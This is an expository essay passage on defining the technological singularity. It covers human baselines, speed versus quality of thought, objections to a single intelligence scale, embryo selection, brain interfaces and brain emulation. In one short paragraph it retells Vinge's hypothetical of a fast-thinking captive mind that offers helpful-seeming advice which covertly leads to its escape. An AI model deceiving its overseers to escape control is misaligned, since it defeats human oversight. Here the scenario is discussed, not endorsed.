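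Hutter co-wrote both papers, so the criticism isn't hostile. The reference machines in the proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has managed to say what a natural one is. Requiring a short translation into some standard language only moves the choice to which language is the standard. Legg and Veness considered the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, and had tried only one machine and some minor variations on it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which covers the prediction method behind the measure, still offers only a partial answer.

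The choice among sensible languages may not matter for a mind far ahead of every human. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent systems. But a switch could easily reverse the ranking of two minds with similar scores, and at the definition's threshold the machine and the person are close. The formula therefore can't settle a close case, though it defines generality well and explains why Deep Blue doesn't count.

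### Which humans

The average adult is the lowest baseline in the literature. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. This baseline is easy to test against, since intelligence tests already compare each person with a large group. But it doesn't work as a baseline for "greater than human", because about half of all adults would exceed it. For greater-than-human intelligence, Chalmers uses a separate term, AI+, which means a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human.

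"The most intelligent human" can mean the most capable single person, whom a machine has to beat overall. Some people instead compare the machine with the best expert in each field, which is a much harder test because no human has ever met that standard. If the toy comparison used the best specialist at each task instead of the single expert, the human scores might be 99, 93, 90, 90 and 92. The AI that had won three tasks and the average would then win only at software.

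The case for using the best experts as the standard is practical. A hospital that needs a diagnosis has no reason to care whether the diagnostician can also write software. A machine that beats specialists at their own work can do something that no available person can. But a machine that could outthink Newton, Darwin and everyone else who ever lived, each taken as a whole person, would fail this standard if one grandmaster could still beat it at chess. It would be odd to say that such a machine wasn't more intelligent than a human.

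Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". This standard is stricter than it first appears, because the machine must beat the best expert in every field by a wide margin, including the best chess player at chess and the best poet at poetry. Good wanted this margin because the machine had to be clearly better than people at designing machines.

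Bostrom's standard is slightly less strict about how many fields a mind must excel in. His 2014 book defines a superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", which allows a few weaknesses. In an earlier essay, he required it to vastly outperform the best human brains in every significant domain, and he counted creativity, social intuition and wisdom as part of intelligence, along with book learning. Both versions leave room for judgment, because somebody has to decide which domains are significant or of interest. This tolerance is sensible, since weakness in a minor skill such as telling jokes shouldn't disqualify a vastly superior mind. But both versions require a mind to exceed humans by a wide margin, while the definition of the singularity requires only that it be more intelligent than humans.

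The highest baseline is humanity's combined output. It is the most relevant baseline for judging whether people could keep up with a machine or stop it, since a machine that outthinks each physicist would still face the whole profession, with its laboratories, computers and division of labor. But it is a poor measure of a mind, because it would rise if the world's population doubled, even if nobody had become smarter. Whether a machine surpassed it would also depend on how many copies of the machine were running. Bostrom notes that people can easily copy an artificial mind, and that each copy starts with everything its predecessors knew. A slightly superhuman artificial physicist might not matter much to physics on its own, but a million copies could outproduce the profession without any of them being cleverer than the first.

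The table applies each baseline to a single copy of three imaginary machines.

| Baseline | Beats the average adult at everything, but few experts | Beats any one person overall, but loses to some specialists | Narrowly beats the best specialist in every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most capable single person | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best expert in each field | No | No | Yes |
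| Good's "any man however clever" | No | No | No, since the margin is too small |
| Bostrom's nearly every field | No | Only if its lead is large and its losses few | No, since the margin is too small |
| Humanity's combined output | No | No | Probably not |

The most capable unenhanced person is still the most natural baseline for the definition, since "greater than human" ordinarily means greater than any human. But identifying that person requires comparing, say, a great mathematician with a great general, which again means deciding how much weight to give different abilities.

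You can often tell whether a machine is more intelligent than the most capable human without ranking people such as Newton and Napoleon against each other. A machine that beats the best specialist at every task on a list also beats every individual at every task, so it surpasses the most capable person, whoever that is and however the tasks are weighted. If a single person is better than the machine at every task, the machine fails under any weighting. Only the cases in between require ranking people.

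Mistakes about the human baseline usually come from changing it between tests. A company might compare its new system with doctors on diagnosis and with the general public on reasoning, then announce that the system is superhuman. Both comparisons may be fair, but the reasoning result shows only that the system outperforms ordinary people, as many individuals can.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

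A mind can outperform people by thinking the same thoughts faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity", or by having thoughts that people couldn't have, which he called "strong superhumanity". He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but argued that the difference between the two is profound. To illustrate this, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

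At a million times normal speed, the dog would live its thousand years in less than nine hours, and the answer would presumably still be no. Vinge added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

He thought weak superhumanity could still be dangerous. In his example, a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards would have years of subjective time to come up with helpful advice that incidentally led to an escape. He guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but at that speed three weeks amount to more than 57,000 years of thought.

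The Singularity Institute's page on the singularity bases the figure of a million on two speed comparisons. The fastest nerve signals travel at 150 meters per second, while light travels at 300 million meters per second, two million times as fast. Most neurons can fire at most 200 times per second, while a computer chip of the time ran at about two billion cycles per second, ten million times as fast. The institute concluded that speeding up thinking at least a million-fold should be physically possible.

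The arithmetic is correct. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so a million-fold speed-up fits a year of thought into just over 31 seconds. The page also gives a figure of under twenty-two hours for the time from Socrates to the present. Socrates was born around 470 BC, and some 2,500 years at 31.6 seconds each come to about 21.9 hours.

A mind on a 2-gigahertz chip would not necessarily think a million times faster than a person, because the ratios compare single parts and a brain has many parts working at once. The same page gives the brain about a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each handles up to 200 signals per second, the total is up to 20 quadrillion per second, ten million times the chip's cycles per second. A chip that handled one signal per cycle would run the mind ten million times too slowly. Real chips do many operations in each cycle, so the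 gap is smaller, but a fast mind needs a lot of hardware working in parallel as well as fast components. The institute's figure is best read as a claim about what physics allows, which is how the institute presented it.

Bostrom's book adds a third way of being better. It distinguishes three forms of superintelligence:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, in the wording of the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* page.
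- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system, according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* page.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all, however many of them try. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains this by the difference between humans and other animals.

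The same guide compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The forms suit different jobs. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually create the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. That may be true, but it doesn't support a claim that the singularity has already happened, because a fast mind that could one day build a better mind hasn't built it yet.

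Groups raise the same difficulty as Vinge's PhD with a workstation. A company can design an airliner, which no single person could do. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense, and says that Bostrom reserved "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups. If an ordinary company counted as a greater-than-human mind, such minds would have existed for centuries, so anyone who wants to count a network of people or programs as one has to explain how it differs from a large company.

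The sources disagree about whether speed alone is enough. Chalmers stipulates that greater speed with no other relevant change does not count as greater intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives a person and a sped-up copy of that person the same score, because the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits however long each action takes. The formula does give a higher score to an agent that needs fewer turns to learn, but that is a different kind of speed.

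The opposing argument is that speed matters because many problems have to be solved in a limited time. A copy of a good physicist running a million times faster would finish a forty-year career in 21 minutes, and would beat the original in every contest with a deadline. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, it seems unreasonable to say that the copy is no more intelligent than the original.

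There is also a technical argument that the distinction doesn't hold. A person with enough paper can carry out any computation by hand, one step at a time, so a person who was fast and patient enough could in principle produce every answer that a better mind would. But somebody would first have to give that person the program to follow, and writing it might require the better mind. The person also wouldn't need to understand the answers.

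On balance, it is safer to follow Chalmers and not count speed alone as greater intelligence. A sped-up average adult would have more time to think but would still make an average adult's mistakes. Anyone who does count speed alone should specify that they mean weak superhumanity, since most people who hear "greater than human intelligence" will imagine the strong kind.

### The objection that there is no single scale

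Deciding whether a mind is more intelligent than a human assumes that "more intelligent" makes sense when the two minds are very different. The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects this assumption in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), arguing that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept".

He invites readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has scientific evidence for any such ranking. Each animal has a bundle of different abilities, some of which exceed ours. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. In his view, artificial minds will be similar bundles, many with kinds of thinking that no animal has, and people will want to call them smarter than us when they are only different.

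Kelly also denies that human minds are general. He says they evolved to keep one species alive on one planet and occupy a corner of the space of possible minds. He doesn't expect machines to be general either, because engineers can't optimize everything at once, and a device that does a bit of everything does none of it as well as a specialized tool. He predicts that AI will exceed people in many dimensions, "but no one entity will do all we do better".

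The computer scientist Nick Szabo makes a similar case from economics. Modern economies depend on extreme specialization, and computers have taken over human abilities piece by piece, starting with arithmetic and then logic, accounting and typesetting. Szabo doubts that general intelligence exists, and he argues that even if it did, specialized machines would soundly beat a general one in the marketplace.

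Critics who call "smarter than humans" meaningless are right that there is no accepted scale for arbitrary minds, as the trouble with Legg and Hutter's reference machine shows, but "meaningless" is too strong. Kelly himself makes a meaningful comparison of one ability when he says that squirrels exceed us at remembering locations. Under the every-task rule, a mind that was better than every human at remembering, calculating, persuading, designing, diagnosing and every other task that matters would be smarter than humans in a clear sense, even without a single scale. Kelly also predicts that no single entity will do everything better than we do, which can be true or false only if the description of such a mind means something.

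Chalmers first sets out his argument for an intelligence explosion using a simple measure of intelligence, then restates it in terms of particular abilities that people can compare between systems, such as skill at programming or at some kind of reasoning. Comparing particular abilities can also help define greater-than-human intelligence.

The trade-off argument shows only that a general machine will probably perform worse than specialized machines built with the same resources. The definition requires the machine to beat humans, and a general machine with far more memory and computing power than a brain could do that at every task, even if some specialized program did better at each one. Szabo's point about the market doesn't rule out such a machine either, because a mind can be smarter than any human and still be a bad investment.

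The reply depends on the phrase "every task that matters", because no mind could pass a test that covered every possible task. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, except that the man shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. An intelligent player will have learned by then to say yes every time, while a dim player who never noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Leike and Hutter prove a general version: if one agent does better than another in some environment that a computer can simulate, it does worse in some other such environment, because there is always one that rewards the second agent's choices and punishes the first's. So somebody has to choose a limited list of tasks, and reasonable people may choose different ones.

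A longer list of tasks is of limited help, because a machine's scores on some tasks are poor evidence about the rest. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a short intelligence test can predict so much. Chalmers warns that these correlations may not hold in artificial systems. Legg and Hutter imagine a computer with separate programs for completing patterns of shapes, continuing number sequences and solving verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless at anything else. Examiners therefore have to test a machine on each ability they intend to make a claim about.

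The reply doesn't settle cases where abilities are uneven. A machine might beat the best humans at 95 of 100 agreed tasks and lose at the other five. A supporter could say that those five don't matter, but anyone can win the argument by choosing the tasks after seeing the scores. Weighting the tasks brings back the scale that the reply was meant to avoid. Bostrom's "virtually all" would count the machine as more intelligent if its lead was large enough, but he doesn't say how many exceptions are too many.

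It also matters which five tasks they are. Few people will care if the machine is bad at recognizing birdsong, but if it can't learn from last week's mistakes, it may do poorly on any project that lasts longer than a week, and its wins on 95 short tests will overstate its ability. In that case, saying where the machine surpasses people and where it doesn't is more accurate than giving a single yes or no.

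## Why the definition sets technology against natural selection

The definition's third condition is that technology must have created the intelligence, so a general mind that could outthink every person who ever lived would still fail the definition if it had evolved naturally. If dolphins evolved over the next few million years into better thinkers than people, for example, that would not be a singularity. The argument for this condition is that natural selection and technology produce intelligence in very different ways, and that only technology is itself a product of intelligence. Without that argument, the condition could look arbitrary, since a dolphin and a machine might be equally intelligent.

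### What natural selection pays for

Natural selection raises intelligence only while more intelligent animals leave more surviving offspring than their neighbors. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, so for most of history it meant having to find more food and a greater risk of starving. Brain size is also limited because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, though David Pearce points out that biotechnology could remove this limit. These limits depend on what our ancestors could feed and give birth to, so they are very weak evidence of how intelligent a mind can be.

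Natural selection also can't favor a change that is harmful now but beneficial later, because every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce. Pearce's essay *The Biointelligence Explosion* describes gaps that natural selection cannot cross for this reason, and predicts that genetic engineers will cross them.

Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, are more cautious. They warn that meddling with complex evolved systems we understand poorly often fails or backfires. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* summarizes their method as asking, of any proposed enhancement, why we have not already evolved to be that way. A good answer might be that the tradeoff has changed, since a brain that needed more energy would have starved a hunter but not someone who lives near a supermarket. Or it might be that evolution did not select for what we value, since a gift for mathematics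 need not bring more children. If nobody can find an answer, the enhancement probably has a hidden drawback. This leaves plenty of room for intelligence above the human level, but it is a reason to distrust a pill that is said to improve memory without any drawback.

### Technology that changes its own cause

Vinge compares how quickly natural selection and human thought solve problems. Animals can adapt, he writes, but often no faster than natural selection works, because "the world acts as its own simulator". If the climate turns cold, bears with thin coats die, and after many generations the survivors' descendants have thick ones. A person facing the same winter can imagine freezing, imagine wearing a bearskin, and have a coat within days. Vinge says that running "what if's" in our heads lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection can. He expected technology to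 run such simulations much faster still, and to make the future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals.

The comparison slightly understates what animals can do, since apes and crows also work some things out before they act. It is also mainly about speed, which doesn't by itself make a mind more intelligent. But the coat maker has another advantage over the bears, because people can discover that a plan is bad by thinking it through, without anyone dying.

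The Singularity Institute's page on the singularity gives a different argument, about causes. With its unstated second step filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the source of all technology.
2. So far, technology has left the human brain much as natural selection made it.
3. If people use technology to create a smarter mind, technology has raised the intelligence that technology comes from.
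4. The smarter mind will be better at building still smarter minds.

At step 3 an effect starts to change its own cause. In ordinary evolution, by contrast, a cleverer ape doesn't make natural selection any better at improving apes. The institute thought this feedback loop would be clearest in an AI that rewrites its own code, and slower at first in people with brain implants who design the next generation of implants.

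Step 4 is the doubtful one, since each mind might be harder to improve than the one before. It belongs to the debate about an intelligence explosion. The third condition needs only the first three steps. They explain why a naturally born genius doesn't count, because she would add to the supply of intelligence but technology would not have produced her.

### Twelve million bytes

The institute also argued that a much smarter mind need not take vastly more resources to build. Its evidence was the chimpanzee. Human brains are three times as large as chimpanzee brains, it said, with six times as much prefrontal cortex, and the two species share 98.4 percent of their DNA. The arithmetic is short:

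- The remaining 1.6 percent of 3 billion base pairs (the letters of DNA) is 48 million base pairs.
- Each letter is one of four, so it takes 2 bits to record, which makes 96 million bits.
- At 8 bits to a byte, that is 12 million bytes.

The institute concluded that "at most twelve million bytes" of extra software turn a chimpanzee into a human. That is about as much data as a few phone photos.

The percentage is still reasonable for the DNA that matches up well. *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for comparing genomes, found a difference of 1.93 percent in that DNA, compared with 1.23 percent in the original chimpanzee genome paper. The problem is the DNA that doesn't match up. When Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) compared nearly gapless genomes of six ape species in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, 12.5 to 27.3 percent of an ape genome failed to align or had no simple one-to-one match.

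| What counts as different | Share of 3 billion base pairs | Bytes at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Original chimpanzee genome paper | 1.23% | 9 million |
| The institute's figure | 1.6% | 12 million |
| *MUMmer4* | 1.93% | 14 million |
| Lowest figure from Yoo and colleagues | 12.5% | 94 million |

Some of the mismatch in the last row comes from fast-changing stretches of DNA, and some from the difficulty of lining up long repeats, so the row doesn't measure the size of the program that makes us clever. The highest figures come from comparing humans with gorillas, but even the two sets of chromosomes inside one gorilla fail to align over 13.8 percent of their length, and that mismatch can't be a difference in intelligence.

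Still, the older method skips some differences that matter. Yoo and colleagues list genes found only in humans, including SRGAP2C and NOTCH2NL, that geneticists associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex. These genes arose when stretches of DNA were duplicated, and a count of changed letters in well-matched DNA can easily miss an extra copy of a gene.

"At most" has another problem. Twelve million bytes would record the changed letters but not their positions. If the changes are scattered at random, the shortest possible list that includes positions takes about 54 million bytes. Other corrections lower the figure. Roughly half the differences arose on the chimpanzee side after the two lineages split between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Some are only differences between individuals, which is why *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* compares several people with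 the apes. Most probably do nothing to the brain. So the institute's 12 million bytes isn't an upper limit on the whole difference, but the part that affects intelligence could well be smaller than that.

The brain figures are not equally reliable. An average human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimeters and a chimpanzee's just under 400, so "threefold" is fair. The page's estimate of a hundred billion neurons has since fallen to about 86 billion. The sixfold difference in prefrontal cortex is the least certain figure, because anatomists disagree about where that region ends in a chimpanzee and whether ours is larger than expected for a brain of our size.

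None of this weakens the modest version of the argument. Going from an ape's mind to ours took no thousandfold increase in anything, and even 94 million bytes would fit easily on an old phone. But the argument is much weaker evidence that engineers will find the next improvement easily. A short sequence can be very hard to find, as with a forgotten twelve-character password, and selection took about six million years to find this one. The institute replied that evolution seems to have sped up rather than met growing difficulty. But that could mean that larger brains became more advantageous, for example because groups were getting larger.

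Some of the gap comes from culture rather than DNA. LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper*, an unfinished draft, says that once people were intelligent enough to sustain a culture, culture took over from evolution and worked faster. A child who grew up without language or teaching would have a full human genome but could do very little of what we mean by human intelligence.

### Whether evolved intelligence has stood still

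The institute's page says that the human brain hasn't changed since the fifteenth century, and that the last genuine improvement to intelligence came a hundred thousand years ago. The wiki draft makes the safer claim that humans haven't had time to evolve new brain architecture.

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives how fast selection can change a trait. R is the change in the average per generation, h² is the share of the variation that children inherit, and S is how far the parents' average, weighted by number of children, exceeds the population average. Suppose that h² is 0.5 and S is 0.2 IQ points, both invented values. The average would then rise by 0.1 points per generation, or 2 points in the twenty generations since the fifteenth century, which is too little to notice. Over ten thousand years, or four hundred generations, the same selection would add 40 points.

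There is some evidence of selection on genetic variants linked to intelligence. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared ancient and modern DNA from western Eurasia and found that variants associated today with higher intelligence-test scores have become more common since the last ice age. By contrast, Augustine Kong and colleagues found that variants associated with longer schooling became slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The ancient result is hard to interpret because researchers measured the link between these variants and test scores in modern people, and the variants may have had different effects in Bronze Age farmers.

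The claim that "nothing has changed" is accurate enough for the past five centuries but probably false for the past ten thousand years. The definition doesn't depend on this claim, because any changes selection has made to us are already part of the human baseline. The argument depends only on selection being slow compared with engineering.

### Schooling, writing and rising test scores

Writing is a technology that makes people better at solving problems. If that counted as technological enhancement, every literate person would be enhanced, and the human baseline would be the most intelligent person who never learned to read. It is more sensible to include schooling, books and writing in the baseline, because they give an evolved brain more to work with and almost everyone a machine would have to surpass has had them.

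The rise in IQ scores is a harder case because it is so large. *SRG 4*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, puts it at about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century, though the trend may be ending. A century at that rate would add 30 points, or two standard deviations, so an average person at the end would outscore about 98 percent of people at the start. If scores simply measured intelligence, and the best thinkers had gained as much as everyone else, better food and cleaner air would have produced greater-than-human minds by the late 1960s.

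The 30-point rise in IQ scores didn't reflect general intelligence as a whole, since the mathematicians of 1900 don't look dim beside their successors. Readers of the guide suggest better nutrition, smaller families and less lead as causes, and one estimates that falling lead exposure raised scores by perhaps 5 points between the late 1970s and early 1990s. Taking lead out of gasoline is very good because it prevents brain damage and lets more people reach a level that evolved brains could already reach, but it doesn't create intelligence greater than that of the best evolved brains.

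### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection goes further, because it changes which brains develop. A clinic fertilizes several eggs, reads each embryo's DNA, adds up the small effects of many variants to get a predicted score, and implants the embryo that scores highest. Natural selection left behind the variation, but people choose from it with laboratory equipment and for their own aims. This meets the third condition, but leaves open how large the gain is.

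The expected gain is the standard deviation of the siblings' predicted scores multiplied by how many standard deviations the best of n random draws usually lies above average. For ten draws, the multiplier is about 1.54. Shulman and Bostrom used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, which gives the gain of about 11.5 points that *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports from their paper. The blogger calls this the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

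Later estimates are lower because the predictors turned out to be weaker. Genetic variance among siblings is only half that in the population, so if a predictor explains a share r² of the variation in IQ, the standard deviation of predicted IQ among siblings is 15 × √(r²/2) points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis, assumed that common variants could explain at least 33 percent of the variation. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* used an upper limit of 14 percent, taken from a large study of siblings.

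| Estimate | Assumption | Expected gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | Best of 10, standard deviation of 7.5 | 11.5 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | Best of 10, ideal predictor | 9 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | Best of 10, best predictor of 2016 | About 3 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | Same predictor, after the usual losses in fertility treatment | 0.39 to 0.68 |
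| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts* | Best of 10, ideal predictor | 6 |

That 14 percent is a theoretical ceiling. The current predictor in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains only 4.9 percent, which gives 3 to 4 points by the same formula. For comparison, a person's scores on the same test, taken a month apart, differ by 8 points on average.

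More embryos don't help much, since the best embryo so far gets harder to beat. *How to Make Superbabies* gives expected gains of about 6 points from 10 embryos, 10.5 from 100, and only 11.5 from 200.

Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, says that parents can already buy tests to help them pick embryos deemed "intelligent", despite substantial clinical uncertainty. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, calls such screening experimental and notes that most of the data come from models, not from children. Embryo selection counts as technology under the definition, but its effect is too small to produce greater-than-human intelligence. Even a gain of 11.5 points would take an average child to a level that more than a fifth of people already exceed.

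Repeated selection could have larger effects than a single round. In what Shulman and Bostrom call iterated embryo selection, technicians would pick the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into sperm and eggs within six months or so, cross them to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Nobody would be born until the last round. In their abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), Shulman and Bostrom expect significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years from ordinary embryo selection, and "very large changes" if sperm and eggs from stem cells work in humans.

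We can roughly estimate how large "very large" would have to be. About a hundred billion people have lived, and if the bell curve held that far out, the most intelligent of them would be nearly 7 standard deviations above average, around IQ 200. At 6 points a round, starting from average donors, reaching that level would take about seventeen rounds, or eight or nine years in the laboratory. The real number of rounds is very uncertain. Each round uses up some of the variation, no test measures an IQ of 200, and nobody knows whether thousands of variants that each help a little would still help when one person has nearly all of them. The method also depends on breakthroughs in cell biology that *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes as distant. But if it worked, it would produce a singularity without AI. Bostrom thinks that genetic technologies might eventually raise a whole population's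 average intelligence above that of anyone who has ever lived.

### Drugs and brain interfaces

Drugs could qualify in principle, but no available drug comes close. Bostrom doubts that drugs hold much promise. The reading group's guide says that creatine, a cheap supplement, might add 3 IQ points in ordinary people, but the researcher it names said only that he wouldn't be surprised if it did. Pearce adds that the effects of drugs wear off and don't build on one another.

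Brain-computer interfaces have a better theoretical claim, since a computer can be expanded beyond the limits the skull sets on the brain. In 1993, Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second directly from the brain would greatly help stroke victims. He estimated that a connection through the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second but would need an enormous web of very precisely placed electrodes. Adding a fast channel to the brain's existing ones looked so difficult to him that he suggested building it into animal embryos, so that the brain could develop around it.

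Bostrom is skeptical about brain implants, and his reasons seem strong. Surgery carries serious health risks. Our eyes already take in information at a rate that would be hard for an implant to match, and the brain is probably slow to process information however it arrives. Direct transfer from one brain to another looks unworkable because each brain stores concepts in its own way. An implant that gave someone perfect recall and instant arithmetic would be useful, but a phone already provides most of that.

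If an interface did succeed, the problem would be deciding whether the greater intelligence belonged to the person or the computer. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), the notes for a talk, paraphrases the novelist David Brin's picture of computers as an extra layer of cortex, with the organic part supplying desires and goals. If the computer does all the thinking that exceeds human ability, it might meet the definition by itself, with the person as its owner. The case for an enhanced human would be stronger if neither the brain nor the machine could do the work alone.

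### Groups and human-computer teams

Vinge meant intelligence amplification to include ordinary tools. In 1993 he proposed letting people and computers enter chess tournaments as teams, and designing office networks so that a working group behaved like a "combination organism". The Internet interested him most. He thought the computer systems of the time would have collapsed from their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, where administrators helped one another. By 2010 he saw "Humans plus the cloud" as evidence of radical intellectual change in human culture. He also noticed that the human side of the network is limited to a few billion people, while the machine side can keep growing.

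Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take this much further, arguing that intelligence has always grown socially. They say that primate intelligence scaled with group size, that language let knowledge accumulate without any one person having to reconstruct it all, and that writing, law and bureaucracy then put social intelligence into institutions. Their best example is a Sumerian scribe who keeps grain accounts without understanding what they do for the economy, using an accounting system that they write "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

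If so, and if writing is a technology, greater-than-human intelligence is about five thousand years old. Evans and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They object to the comparison, saying the meaning of "human scale" is unclear when human intelligence is already collective.

They are right that no one reaches the baseline alone. Newton had books, teachers and letters from other mathematicians. But the scribe easily meets the first condition, generality, better than the grain accounts do. The accounts did one job, while he could also raise children, settle a quarrel and notice that the roof was about to collapse. A system can produce results that none of its members understands and still be unable to take up a new problem, as is true of most bureaucracies.

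Their evidence from AI is more interesting, though I would read it differently from how they do if the question is the definition.

They report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, do better on hard problems partly because their written reasoning resembles a debate, with different voices questioning and correcting one another. Accuracy rose when the researchers strengthened this back-and-forth. This blurs the line between one mind and several. It also means a single machine can contain the whole debate, and examiners can test that machine against a person as they would any other machine.

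Teams that include people are harder to judge, because someone has to decide which tools the human they are compared with may use. A computer improves a doctor's performance, but so does a textbook. If the baseline includes every tool people have, it rises with each invention and no team can ever pass it. If it includes none, a clerk with a calculator passes it at arithmetic. Anyone who claims that a team has greater-than-human intelligence should first specify the baseline tools, such as books and paper, and then show that the team does better across many kinds of work.

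For large groups, the fairest comparison is with other large groups. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organizations of humans, and includes big collectives of AI agents among the ways it might arise. This standard is higher than the one the definition sets for a single mind, but it keeps an ordinary company from counting as superhuman merely because it has many employees. It can be applied to a collective of AI agents, but not really to humanity plus the Internet, which already contains every organization it might be compared with. The only comparison left is with humanity before the Internet, and superiority over that would be hard to tell apart from ordinary progress.

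## Mind uploading and humanlike AI: possible routes, not requirements

The technological singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which requires neither mind uploading nor humanlike AI. The definition leaves open how the new mind works, what it wants and whether it feels anything. A singularity might still come about by moving human minds into computers or by building a machine that is something like a person, which is one reason many people mistake these routes for the singularity itself.

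### What uploading would involve

Mind uploading means copying a particular brain in enough detail that a computer can run the mind. Researchers usually call it whole brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe three steps:

1. Record. While the animal is alive, researchers measure the activity of its neurons, either with electrodes or with fluorescent molecules that light up when a neuron is active. They may also switch particular neurons on or off to see what happens.
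2. Map. After the animal dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and scan each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is a connectome.
3. Simulate. They build a computer model with that wiring and adjust it until it reproduces the recorded activity. Then they test it against recordings they had held back, or connect it to a simulated body and watch what it does.

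The second step destroys the brain, so with these methods nobody could be uploaded and also walk out of the clinic.

A connectome, the map of a brain's neural connections, isn't enough by itself to emulate a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares scanning a brain to reading the weights of an artificial neural network, which set how strongly its units affect one another. Running the network also requires knowing what each unit does with its inputs. Neuroscientists can't yet work that out for neurons from a brain's structure, so they need recordings from the living animal.

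Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match the original's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if you asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

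### How far brain emulation has come

Researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals. The largest covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, even with AI doing part of it. An earlier project, FlyWire, mapped 139,255 neurons in the brain of a female fly. Most of the other figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues and describe the field in 2025.

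| Animal | Neurons | Mapped down to single connections | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Basic behaviors, with a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections unfinished | Mostly single circuits |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain, both sexes | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
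| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimeter, about 120,000 neurons | Whole cortex, almost 10 million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, about 16,000 cells, of which people had fully corrected 104 | 86 billion simplified neurons |

At the male fly's rate, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labor. Better software is quickly reducing the labor needed, and the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's.

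Recording brain activity is further behind. By 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The best result covered about 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain, but the recording was too slow to catch individual signals.

As the human row of the table shows, researchers have simulated as many neurons as the human brain contains but have mapped almost none of the brain itself. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a team at Fudan University in China ran a model of 86 billion neurons in 2024 on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. No one has a human connectome to put into such a model, so the simulation did not copy any particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat human-scale runs as tests of feasibility.

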